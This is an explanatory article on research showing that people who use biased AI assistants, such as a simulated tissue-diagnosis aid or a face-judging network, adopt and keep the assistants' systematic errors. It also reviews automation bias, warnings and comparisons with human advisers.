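# How AI assistants pass their errors and norms to the people learning from them

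## How a learner can take on an assistant's errors and norms

An AI assistant is a system that offers suggestions which a person may accept, edit or ignore. Such assistants draft replies for customer support agents, complete code for programmers and propose diagnoses to doctors. Many users are novices, who are still learning the skill the task needs. For example, a trainee in a hospital laboratory might sort images of tissue into healthy and diseased. The assistant's answer appears above each image, and the trainee presses one of two buttons. The answer is nearly always right, but it is always wrong on one kind of sample, in which two colours of cell are almost in balance. Some months later, the system is down for a shift and the trainee has to sort the images alone.

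A trainee who learns from an assistant may go on to repeat its mistakes, and so may other trainees who learned from the same system. Learners may also pick up patterns that are not mistakes, such as the tone of letters drafted by software or the way a ranking of job applicants favours some kinds of people over others.

For one assistant's error to become a workforce's error, four things must all be true:

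1. The assistant is wrong in a systematic way, with the same mistake on the same kind of case.
2. The novice accepts the wrong suggestion. The share of suggestions, or of cases, in which a person uses what the assistant offered is that person's adherence.
3. The novice goes on making the mistake when working without the assistant. This is carry-over, which some papers call inheritance of bias.
4. Many colleagues keep the same mistake, which makes it a shared error.

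If any of these fails, the damage is smaller. When a novice follows bad advice but retains nothing from it, the problem ends once the vendor fixes the software, whereas a novice who has learned the error still has it after the fix. Colleagues with different bad habits can also catch each other's mistakes, which is much less likely when they all learned the same habit.

### Why a systematic error can become a rule

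In this research, bias means a systematic error in judgement, whether or not prejudice comes into it. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a bias. A scale that reads two kilos heavy on some days and two kilos light on others has none, although on any given day it is just as far out. For a task with a numerical answer, the difference fits on one line:

suggestion = truth + b + e

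Here b is the bias, which is the same in every case, and e is a random error that differs from case to case. Over n cases, the average of the random errors shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n, while b stays the same. A person who picks up the general tendency of the suggestions therefore picks up the bias.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* by showing 120 people clouds of moving dots and asking what percentage moved from left to right. Each person did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by about 25 points on average, and one added random noise with a standard deviation of 30 points to the correct percentage. The biased and noisy algorithms had the same average absolute error. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing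 the algorithm's answer, so they could not simply copy it.

With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates rose from 0.62 to 2.66 points too high. With the noisy one, they ended 1.15 points too high, which was not statistically different from the start. The formula above predicts roughly this, because over 30 trials the noisy algorithm's random errors average out to within about 5.5 points of zero (30/√30), while the biased algorithm's 25-point error remains. The drift was only about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias, but it grew with exposure. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm over five blocks of trials, their estimates shifted by about five points on average, and the shift grew by roughly one point per block.

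Most jobs involve categories more than percentages, and the comparable evidence on categories comes from language learning. In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) taught adults and children aged five and six a miniature language in which either "ka" or "po" followed every noun. Both versions of the language used the two words in the same proportions, 67% to 33%, but in one version each noun always took the same word, and in the other the word was random. The children could learn the predictable pattern, including the rarer word, so rarity alone does not stop a learner from acquiring a form. When the word was random, the adults reproduced the mixture they had heard, while the children made it more regular.

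Children can learn a language without adopting their teachers' inconsistent errors. *When learners surpass their models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004) describes Simon, a deaf boy whose only models of American Sign Language were his parents, who had learned it after the age of 15 and made many inconsistent mistakes. At seven, Simon signed far more consistently than they did, and on most of the grammatical forms tested he equalled children whose parents were native signers.

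Adult novices at work are presumably more like the adults in the language experiment. An assistant's random errors may well make them less consistent, but only a systematic error contains a rule for them to learn ("samples that look like this are diseased"), and none of the assistant's other answers contradict it.

### Automation bias

A pattern in an assistant's suggestions matters little if people reject the bad ones. The main reason to expect people to often accept them is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little checking, even when it is wrong. Researchers first studied it in cockpits and control rooms. By the early 1980s, specialists in industrial process control had noticed that automation leaves operators with the hardest moments of the job and takes away the daily practice that would prepare them for those moments. Aviation psychologists then studied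 what people do while the machine is running. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. They described the bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's prompts instead of looking carefully at the instruments and thinking through what they find.

People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a fracture because no alert appeared.

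In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka tested eighty students on a simulated flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and reported waypoints on a map. Some also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

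Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was usually right. An employer who looked only at the total scores would have bought the aid without noticing the new errors.

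The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at a little over 80% when it was 94%. General doubt about a machine evidently does not lead people to check a particular instruction. Some never look at the gauge, while others look but discount what they see or fail to take it in.

Unlike Skitka's students, who had gauges to consult, novices may have only their own knowledge to check an assistant's claims against. Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that readers catch wrong claims by testing them against what they already know, so useful checking requires prior knowledge. Beginners have less of it, and they can't tell from fluent, confident prose that a claim is wrong. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) report in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* that even among advanced medical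 students, more than a third in one experiment failed to notice wrong answers from a language model.

Automation bias explains only why people follow an aid's output. Skitka's experiment ended with the aid still switched on, so it doesn't show whether the students would have kept making the same mistakes once it was switched off. Kubsch makes a similar distinction between relying on an output for a single decision and making it part of what one knows.

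### Errors, norms and skills

People who worry that AI harms trainees may have different outcomes in mind, and these call for different remedies. Abdulnour and colleagues name three. In "mis-skilling", an AI system's errors or bias reinforce incorrect behaviour. "Deskilling" is losing a skill one already had, and "never-skilling" is failing to develop an essential one.

A laboratory trainee who has learned from an assistant to call a certain kind of healthy tissue diseased has taken on an error. An experienced technician who could once sort tissue images quickly by eye, but no longer can after three years of reading the assistant's labels, has lost a skill. A newcomer who pressed the suggested button from the first day and never learned what diseased tissue looks like has failed to develop that skill. The newcomer hasn't absorbed any particular false belief, but will guess on a shift without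 the assistant, and the errors will follow no consistent pattern.

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which applies lessons from aviation to medicine, argues that young clinicians who train alongside AI are at greater risk of never-skilling or mis-skilling than of deskilling, because they have not yet built the skills that an older doctor might lose. Grover, a physician who writes about medical training, does not regard never-skilling as harmful in every case. He thinks some of it is almost certain to happen, because insisting on manual work is inefficient where a safe automated method exists, and that the profession has to decide which skills to let go. This argument does not extend to mis-skilling, since a profession has no reason to want its members to hold a false rule.

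The medical vocabulary has no word for taking on a norm, a standard of what is good, proper or normal. Suppose the laboratory's assistant also drafts the written findings, in short sentences that express no doubt. The trainee starts to write that way without being asked, and to find an older colleague's longer, more hesitant reports unprofessional. The trainee's idea of a good report has changed, even though the trainee's own reports may contain nothing false and the trainee may lack no skill.

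Norms are harder to test than errors because they have no answer key. A researcher can count how often a learner misjudges whether a tissue sample is diseased, but there is no correct level of warmth for an apology to a customer. The researcher instead has to record what people prefer, show some of them the assistant's output, and check whether their preferences move further towards it than those of people who saw something else.

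Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results were white men. They then showed 100 people sets of six faces, differing in race and gender, and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants next saw the generated images, others saw abstract fractal patterns, and everyone repeated the task. Only those who had seen the generated images chose white men more often than before. The experiment shows that the images changed people's idea of a typical financial manager. Showing that the change was for the worse takes a further argument, and Glickman and Sharot base theirs on employment figures (in the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race). No such figures exist for the tone of an e-mail, so a novice who drifts towards the assistant's style may be getting worse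 or may just be learning the trade.

### How a study can test each link

Most of the reliable studies use random assignment, in which chance decides who works with the assistant. Without it, differences between users and non-users are hard to interpret, because people who choose to use an assistant may already be weaker at the task, more eager, or busier, and any of these traits could explain the difference. Random assignment spreads such traits across both groups, and does so more evenly when the groups are larger.

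Researchers can study adherence by planting wrong suggestions and counting how many people use them. Overall adherence is a poor guide to how readily people take on errors, since it is sensible to follow an assistant that is usually right. A comparison group without the assistant is also useful, because some people would have made the same mistake unaided.

Showing carry-over requires a removal test, in which researchers take the assistant away and compare its former users with people who never had it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran one with a simulated diagnosis task much like the trainee's. Good results with the assistant switched on are no substitute for this test. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that assisted performance is an unreliable sign of what a clinician has learned, partly because the effort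 an assistant removes is often what makes learning last. He therefore calls for periodic "AI-off" assessments.

A removal test can also separate a learned error from a missing skill, but the researcher has to look at which cases former users get wrong, because a single accuracy score doesn't show this. Former users who do worse on every kind of case probably never formed the skill, or have lost it. If they do worse only on the cases that the assistant got wrong, and err in the same direction, they have taken on its error.

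Finding out whether people share errors or norms requires measuring variety across them, for example by checking how similar their texts are or how often they fail on the same cases. Averages don't show this, because ten workers have the same error rate whether each gets a different case wrong or all get the same one wrong. Homogenization is researchers' term for a fall in the variety of what different people write, think of or decide.

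Studies of such different tasks report their results in different units, so many of them also give an effect size. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals differ:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. When the same people are measured twice, researchers often divide the average change by the spread of the individual changes. By that measure, the drift under the biased algorithm in the dot experiment had a d of 0.28, so roughly six in ten people moved in the algorithm's direction. In the longer follow-up, d was 0.72, or about three in four people. The importance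 of an effect doesn't depend only on d, since a large effect can concern something trivial and a small one can be serious if it applies to millions of medical cases.

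## A simulated diagnosis task in which errors outlasted the AI

A series of psychology experiments from Spain closely resembles the case of the laboratory trainee who loses a faulty assistant. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease with help from an invented AI. They then took the AI away and counted how often the people who had used it kept making its mistake.

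### The task

Each image was a square of 2,500 small cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, scattered at random. Participants had to decide whether the tissue came from a patient with "Lindsay Syndrome", which Vicente and Matute had made up so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. The rule was simple. A sample with more dark cells than light ones is positive, and a sample with more light cells is negative. (Half the participants learned the reverse rule, to balance out any effect of the colours themselves. The examples here use the first version.)

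The samples came in six mixes, written with the dark share first: 80/20, 70/30, 60/40, 40/60, 30/70 and 20/80. Before the real task, everyone practised on twelve samples and had to classify at least five of the last six correctly, so they had all shown that they could use the right rule.

People in the assisted group then saw a coloured label, "positive" or "negative", above each sample. They thought it was an AI system's recommendation, but the researchers had fixed every label in advance. The main version of the task had 60 samples, ten of each mix. The labels were correct on 50 and wrong on all ten 40/60 samples. A 40/60 sample contains 1,000 dark cells and 1,500 light ones, so it is negative, but it was labelled "positive". People who worked without the assistant rarely classified these samples as positive, so people could see that the label was wrong if they looked carefully.

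### Errors with the assistant on and off

Experiment 1 measured only adherence. Of 169 psychology students, 85 were randomly assigned to work with the assistant and 84 to work alone. The assisted students misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for those working alone, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.59).

Experiment 2 added a removal test. Vicente and Matute recruited 199 people through Prolific, a platform that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and gave the assistant to 100 of them. After the usual 60 samples, both groups classified another 25 on their own. With the assistant on, its users got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% in the other group. They also made the mistake more often in the second half of this phase than in the first, much as people drifted further with practice in the moving-dots experiment. After removal, the former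 users still got 18% wrong, against 5%. The part of the error rate that the assistant was responsible for therefore shrank as follows:

excess with the assistant = 0.35 − 0.06 = 0.29

excess after removal = 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13

share remaining = 0.13 / 0.29 ≈ 45%

A little more than half of the extra errors disappeared when the labels were removed, presumably because people had followed the labels without learning anything from them. The rest carried over to the work people did without labels.

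In Experiment 3, 197 people from the same platform classified 40 samples with the assistant and 40 without it, with the order of the two phases randomized. Here the assistant was wrong on ten of the 40 samples. The 98 people who started with the assistant misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples while using it and 33% afterwards, a drop that was not statistically significant.

No group worked alone in both phases, so the nearest comparison is the 7% error rate of the people who started without the assistant. Measured against that rate, the excess error fell from 30 to 26 percentage points, so nearly nine-tenths of it remained. This comparison is rougher than the one in Experiment 2 because the two groups did their unaided samples at different points in the session. It is also unclear why so much more of the error remained than in Experiment 2. It may be because the assistant was less accurate,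 the phases had different lengths, or the screens showed explicitly when the AI was on or off.

The averages probably describe very few people. If all 98 people had had the same 33% chance of making the assistant's mistake on each of the ten samples, their individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15, but the actual figure was 0.38. Some people must have made the mistake on most of these samples, while many others made it rarely or never.

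Both removal phases also included five samples of a new kind, with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These 50/50 samples had no right answer, and the assistant had never labelled one. Former users still tended to put them in the category that the assistant had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples. In Experiment 2 they did this with an average of 2.91 of the five, compared with 2.15 for people who had always worked alone (d = 0.37). In Experiment 3 the averages were 3.72 and 2.65 (d = 0.61). Because the bias had spread to a new kind of case, an employer who rechecked only the cases that a faulty system had handled would miss some of its effects.

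### Why noticing errors and practising first did not help

At the end of the session, Vicente and Matute asked people whether they had noticed any errors in the AI's recommendations. In Experiment 2, 58% of the assisted group said yes, as did 80.7% of participants in Experiment 3. Many of those who said yes had still followed the AI's bad advice.

In a later experiment by the same researchers, people told nothing about the assistant's accuracy guessed that 22.3% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 16.7%. Groups given more information guessed less accurately but had lower error rates. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulator, the uninformed group was not protected from error by a general doubt about the assistant.

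Vicente and Matute expected practice without the assistant to protect people from its errors, and they designed Experiment 3 partly to test this. The 99 people who began alone got only 7% of the 40/60 samples wrong. Once they had the AI's help, they got 37% wrong, the same rate as the people who had used it from the start.

These people probably had the skill they needed, since they knew the rule and had just applied it to 40 samples. Vicente and Matute suggest that the label drew attention away from the sample, because a coloured word is much easier to take in than a field of 2,500 dots. They also suggest that people adopted a general policy of following the advice to avoid weighing each recommendation. Practice also gave people little reason to trust their own judgement over the label. Nobody told them whether each answer was right, so they could not learn that they were better than the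 assistant on close calls. Giving way when the assistant disagreed with them about a hard sample may even have seemed sensible, since it was right about the easy ones.

This result concerns only adherence. The people who practised first still had the assistant on when the session ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have dropped the error more quickly than the others once the assistant was turned off.

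### A slow recovery or a new rule

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors that remained. People who have stopped looking closely at the samples may need time to take full control of the task again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. If the first explanation is right, workers would need a warm-up period whenever the system goes down. A false rule would last until somebody corrected it or the worker forgot it.

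The evidence favours a learned rule over inattention. If people had only been slow to start paying attention, they should have made fewer errors as they worked through the unaided samples, but in Experiment 3 errors did not fall significantly between the first five 40/60 samples and the last five. Inattention also doesn't easily explain the results for the 50/50 samples, which had no majority colour to notice.

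A 60/40 sample is as close to balance as a 40/60 one, so people who are simply careless should misclassify both about equally often. Former users' errors instead went almost entirely in the assistant's direction. After the assistant was removed in Experiment 2, they misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples but only 2% of the 60/40 samples, which was no worse than the 3% among people who had worked alone. In Experiment 3, the corresponding figures were 33% and 1%.

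Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, describe the assistant's error as a shifted decision threshold. If x is the share of dark cells in a sample, the two rules are:

correct rule: positive if x > 0.5

assistant's rule: positive if x > c, with c somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4

The assistant's rule reproduces all 60 labels, right and wrong. A person who fully adopted it would misclassify every 40/60 sample, call every 50/50 sample positive and make no mistakes on any other mix. The former users' answers leaned toward this pattern in all three respects, though on average they were far from following the rule completely.

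In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among 86 medical students, half of whom did the task with the assistant and half without. The assisted students misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples with the assistant on and 26% after it was turned off, compared with 1% in the control group both times. They put 76% of the 50/50 samples in the assistant's category, compared with 39% in the control group. Vicente and colleagues conclude that the students could infer and adopt the assistant's criterion just by seeing enough labeled samples, without any explanation.

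The former users also did slightly better on the remaining samples, making almost no errors after the AI was removed, while the control group got about 2% wrong. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a modest training effect of accurate advice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shifted threshold could produce both the benefit and the harm. Moving the threshold away from the 60/40 mix makes those samples easier to classify but puts the 40/60 samples on the wrong side.

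Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also object to the significance tests in the medical-student study, which treat every answer as an independent observation. Each student gave many answers, and a student who has adopted the false rule will get several samples wrong for the same reason, so the study contains less evidence than the number of answers suggests. The main result holds even under a harsh correction. If each of the 43 students in a group counted as only one yes-or-no answer, the gap between 26% and 1% would still be more than three times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a gap. The small benefit is much less certain, because a few inattentive students in the control group could have produced it.

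None of this completely rules out a slow recovery, and both processes could occur together. People reported in the questionnaires how accurate and trustworthy they found the assistant. Also asking them which rule they thought they were applying at the end would have helped settle the question.

### Warnings about AI error

An employer could add a one-sentence warning to the start-up screen at almost no cost. In 2026, Vicente and Matute tested several such warnings in three further experiments, each with 60 AI-aided samples followed by 25 unaided ones.

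Experiment 1 varied what 175 university students read about the assistant's accuracy. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, a second read the logically equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. With the assistant on, the error rates on the 40/60 samples were 0.13 in the "20% wrong" group, 0.20 in the "80% correct" group and 0.29 in the uninformed group. After the assistant was removed, the three groups' rates were 0.07, 0.13 and 0.19, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

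The paper's abstract states that emphasising the risk of error made people less likely to follow bad suggestions and to acquire the AI's bias. The first claim has some support, since the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group in the second half of the aided phase. The second is based on a difference measured after the AI was removed, which may be due to chance. The advice to state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate also has weak support, because the groups that read the two versions did not differ significantly.

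For Experiment 2, Vicente and Matute wrote a more general message and moved the assistant's error to the 60/40 samples. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that AI can help to reduce human error, and about half also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. Averaged over the two versions of the classification rule, the warned group misclassified about 17% of the critical samples with the assistant on and about 14% after it was removed, compared with about 30% and 28% in the unwarned group. The overall difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.005) and about as large after removal as before. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best support for warnings. However, no group worked alone throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the assistant.

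Experiment 3 filled that gap by repeating the second experiment with 243 people, 78 of whom read the warning but never had the assistant. With the assistant on, the warning made hardly any difference. Warned users got 32% of the critical samples wrong and unwarned users 35%, while people working alone got 4% wrong. After the assistant was removed, the error rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for those who had never had the assistant.

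After the AI was removed, the unwarned group differed significantly from the people who had worked alone, and the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning reduced carry-over, but these two results do not show that the warned and unwarned groups differ from each other, and the direct comparison between them was not significant. The warned group's difference from the people who had worked alone (t = 2.08) would also pass the usual threshold for significance as a single planned comparison. It fell short only after the researchers corrected for the many pairs of groups and phases they had compared. The warned group's rate of 15% is exactly halfway between the other two groups' rates, so the best estimate is that the warning halved the carry-over, though even this is uncertain.

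The table compares the removal tests that had some kind of unassisted comparison group. Error rates are for the samples that the assistant always got wrong, and the comparison group's rate is in brackets.

| Participants | Error rate with the assistant | Error rate after removal | Share of the excess that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, 2023, Experiment 2 | 0.35 (0.06) | 0.18 (0.05) | 45% |
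| Online volunteers, 2023, Experiment 3 | 0.37 (0.07) | 0.33 (0.07) | 87% |
| Medical students, 2025 | 0.35 (0.01) | 0.26 (0.01) | 74% |
| Online volunteers without a warning, 2026, Experiment 3 | 0.35 (0.04) | 0.24 (0.06) | 58% |
| Online volunteers with a warning, 2026, Experiment 3 | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.15 (0.06) | 32% |

Adherence was stable, with error rates between 32% and 37% in every row. The share of errors that persisted after the assistant was gone varied much more, but the groups were small, so each percentage is only a rough estimate.

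Warnings did not visibly stop the bias from spreading to the 50/50 samples. They made no significant difference there in the first two experiments of 2026, and in the third, people who had used the assistant leaned its way more than those who had not. Perhaps a warning mainly makes people look harder, which helps only when a sample has a majority colour. Other protections, such as having people commit to an answer before they see the advice, work differently and have been studied separately.

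### How far the results reach

In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, calls the design of the 2023 experiments "almost flawless" as psychology. He says the experiments have very limited implications for doctors and the tools they actually use, because the participants were not medical professionals and the software was not a real diagnostic product.

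Testing medical students in 2025 answered only part of this objection. They may have taken a medical task more seriously than online volunteers did, but their training gave them no advantage in comparing two colours. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited practising physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Their task also provided information about how each decision had turned out, which the tissue task did not.

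Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The AI's classification did not predict who would benefit. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both (70 minus 20). In the second experiment the drug did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it, but the physicians rated it at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2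 for the second.

The physicians failed to learn from the outcomes partly because their own treatment choices affected the outcomes they saw. At those treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, against about 14 of the other 30, because more of them received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, but on average only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated. Vinas and colleagues did not take the AI away and test the physicians on new patients, so their experiments show that physicians failed to correct a wrong classification, but not that the error carried over to new patients without the AI. The experiments do suggest that neither having a medical qualification nor seeing patients' outcomes reliably protects against such errors.

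Telling people directly whether each answer was right might work better. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment of this kind by Cabitza and Vicente, in which 289 medical students worked on a different simulated diagnosis. Some cases depended on a criterion the students had not been told about. On those cases, students who had received feedback on their own answers and the AI's later scored 56% without help, while students who had received only the AI's advice scored 48%. But the correct answer to every such case was "positive", and the feedback group did slightly worse on the other cases (74% against 78%). The feedback may have taught them to recognise the hidden criterion, or just made them more inclined to answer "positive". The experiment doesn't show whether feedback can remove an error someone has already learned.

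The short time span is a more serious limitation. The 2023 paper states that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but its participants did the unaided samples straight after the aided ones. Very similar online sessions in 2026 took 13 to 14 minutes, and no participants returned the next day. A rule learned in ten minutes might fade just as fast, whereas a trainee who meets the same error every week for months might learn it much more firmly. These experiments cannot show whether either happens.

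These experiments may overstate or understate how readily people learn errors from a real assistant. The simulated assistant was wrong on every sample of one easily described type and right on everything else, which made its false rule about as easy to learn as a rule can be. A real diagnostic model may fail on only some cases of a given type, and its users may be unable to see the feature that causes the errors. The online participants of 2026 also received only about £1.30 for completing the task and had little reason to check every label. On the other hand, everyone in these experiments already knew the correct rule and could see the evidence against the assistant. Novices at work often have neither advantage. Vicente and colleagues argue that flawed advice could therefore do more harm in harder tasks, though they did not test one.

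It is also unclear how much it mattered that the advice came from an AI. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Scientific American that a machine may mislead people more than a human adviser would, because people show doubt through pauses and gestures, while software presents right and wrong answers with the same apparent confidence. The tissue experiments can't test her argument because nobody received the same labels from a human colleague.

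## Judging faces with a biased AI and with other people

A senior technician who misjudges one kind of tissue can pass the mistake on to a trainee, just as an AI assistant can, so the harm an assistant does depends partly on what the trainee would have learned from a colleague instead. Glickman and Sharot, who ran the moving-dots experiment, made this comparison with a task about faces. Their paper covers 1,401 participants in total, and in its main experiment some people learned from an AI and others learned from people.

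### From people to a network and back

In the first stage, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy expression in 50 steps, so each had a score from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy), and each group had a correct answer. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. Glickman and Sharot counted "more sad" as 1 and "more happy" as 0, and defined bias as the average answer minus one half:

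bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

Here C₁ to Cₙ are a person's n answers. Someone who calls 70 out of 100 groups "more sad" has a bias of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The 50 people classified 53% of the groups as more sad, a small but statistically significant bias. Glickman and Sharot then used all 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to sort images from labelled examples. When they tested it on 300 new groups, half of them sad, it classified 65% as more sad, a bias of 15 points compared with three for the people.

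In the third stage, 50 new people judged 150 groups alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged another 300. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did in 33% of the cases where the two differed. Their first answers showed what they had learned, because they gave each one before seeing the network's answer for that group. Over the 300 groups, 56.3% of first answers were "more sad". The figure rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, by which time people had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias.

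### Why the network exaggerated the bias

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. To check, they trained it on four sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
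| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

In the last row, the labels are random, so nothing in the faces helps to predict them, and the best policy is to give the more common answer every time. A network that always answers "more sad" matches 53% of the labels. One that answered "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match only about 50% (0.53² + 0.47²). Because training rewards matches, a slight imbalance in the labels led the network to answer "more sad" every time. With accurate labels, the faces are enough to determine almost every answer, so leaning towards "sad" would reduce the number of matches.

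People's answers fall between these extremes. An accuracy of 63% and a bias of three points imply that people said "more sad" for about 66% of the sad groups and 40% of the happy ones. Many groups were hard to judge because the average of 12 random faces is usually close to the middle of the scale (its standard deviation is about four points out of 50). Suppose people call a very slightly happy group "more sad" 51 times out of 100. A network that learns from their answers and chooses the likelier one will call such a group "more sad" every time. If every happy group had looked equally happy, the network would have judged them all correctly, because people would have called each one "more sad" only about 40% of the time.

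The network was also slightly more accurate than the people it learned from, at 66% against 63%. Anyone choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the network, despite its having five times the bias, and a novice with no better source could reasonably have deferred to it.

This was a small network built for a single task, and large language models learn differently, but there is some evidence that they exaggerate biases too. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was more biased than people when it inferred competence from the shape of a face. A choice between two options can turn a slight bias into a definite answer, as it did with the sad and happy faces, but GPT-4o also showed the larger bias when it gave ratings on a nine-point scale. However, the prompts told the model to rely on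 its instincts when unsure, and the researchers want to see the result repeated with other prompts.

Two of the same researchers make a broader claim in a commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026). They argue that models pass exaggerated biases to their users, whose decisions become training data for the next model, so the bias compounds with each generation. The face experiment supports the claim that models pass exaggerated biases to users. It did not test whether the bias would keep growing, because Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the third group's answers.

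### The same task with human advisers

To compare this with human learning, another 50 people took the network's place. They first did the task alone, as the first group had. Next they saw 100 groups of faces, each with the answer of someone from the first stage and a running count of the "more sad" and "more happy" answers so far. They then judged ten new groups alone and called 54.8% of them more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. Fifty more people went through the third stage with these human answers and knew that the answers came from a person. Their own first answers barely changed, from 50.6% "more sad" to 51.5%, and the bias did not grow over time. They changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements.

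Glickman and Sharot conclude that bias grows more in exchanges between people and AI than in exchanges among people. But part of the difference arose because the human advisers had less bias to pass on. People who saw the network's answers shifted by 6.4 points, or about 40% of its bias. The same share of the human advisers' bias would have been two points, which falls within the 95% confidence interval for the shift in the human condition (about −1 to 3). So the experiment does not show that people pick up less bias from a person than from an equally biased machine.

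Two further groups of 50 help separate the effect of the answers from the effect of where people thought they came from. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person. The other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the rise in "more sad" first answers since baseline, and the second is how often people changed their answer after a disagreement.

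| | Believed the adviser was an AI | Believed the adviser was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the network's answers | 6.4 points; 33% | 3.9 points; 17% |
| Saw people's answers | 2.5 points; 32% | 0.9 points; 11% |

Whether people gave way in a disagreement depended mostly on whether they thought they were dealing with an AI or a person. They gave way about a third of the time when they thought it was an AI, even if it was really another person. How much bias they learned depended more on the answers they saw. On average, seeing the network's answers added about 3.4 points of bias, while believing the answers came from an AI added about 2.1. The effect of that belief was not significant over the whole session, but it grew significantly from block to block.

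Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans*, give three reasons why people may learn faster from AI than from one another. An AI's answers contain less random variation, it can produce persuasive arguments, and people often credit it with superior knowledge. The table is consistent with the first and third reasons, but persuasive arguments could not have contributed because the network gave none.

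Celeste Kidd's point that software shows no doubt may help explain the effect of the label "AI". In seven preregistered experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person or a machine make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed. They rated the machine as more confident even when its accuracy and speed were identical to the person's. This illusion was weaker for categorising emotions than for a visual test or a general-knowledge quiz. The label might therefore influence people more in factual work than it did when they judged sad and happy faces.

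*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes an experiment in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was right half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with a more favourable view of AI judged the faces less accurately.

### When groups of people amplify a bias

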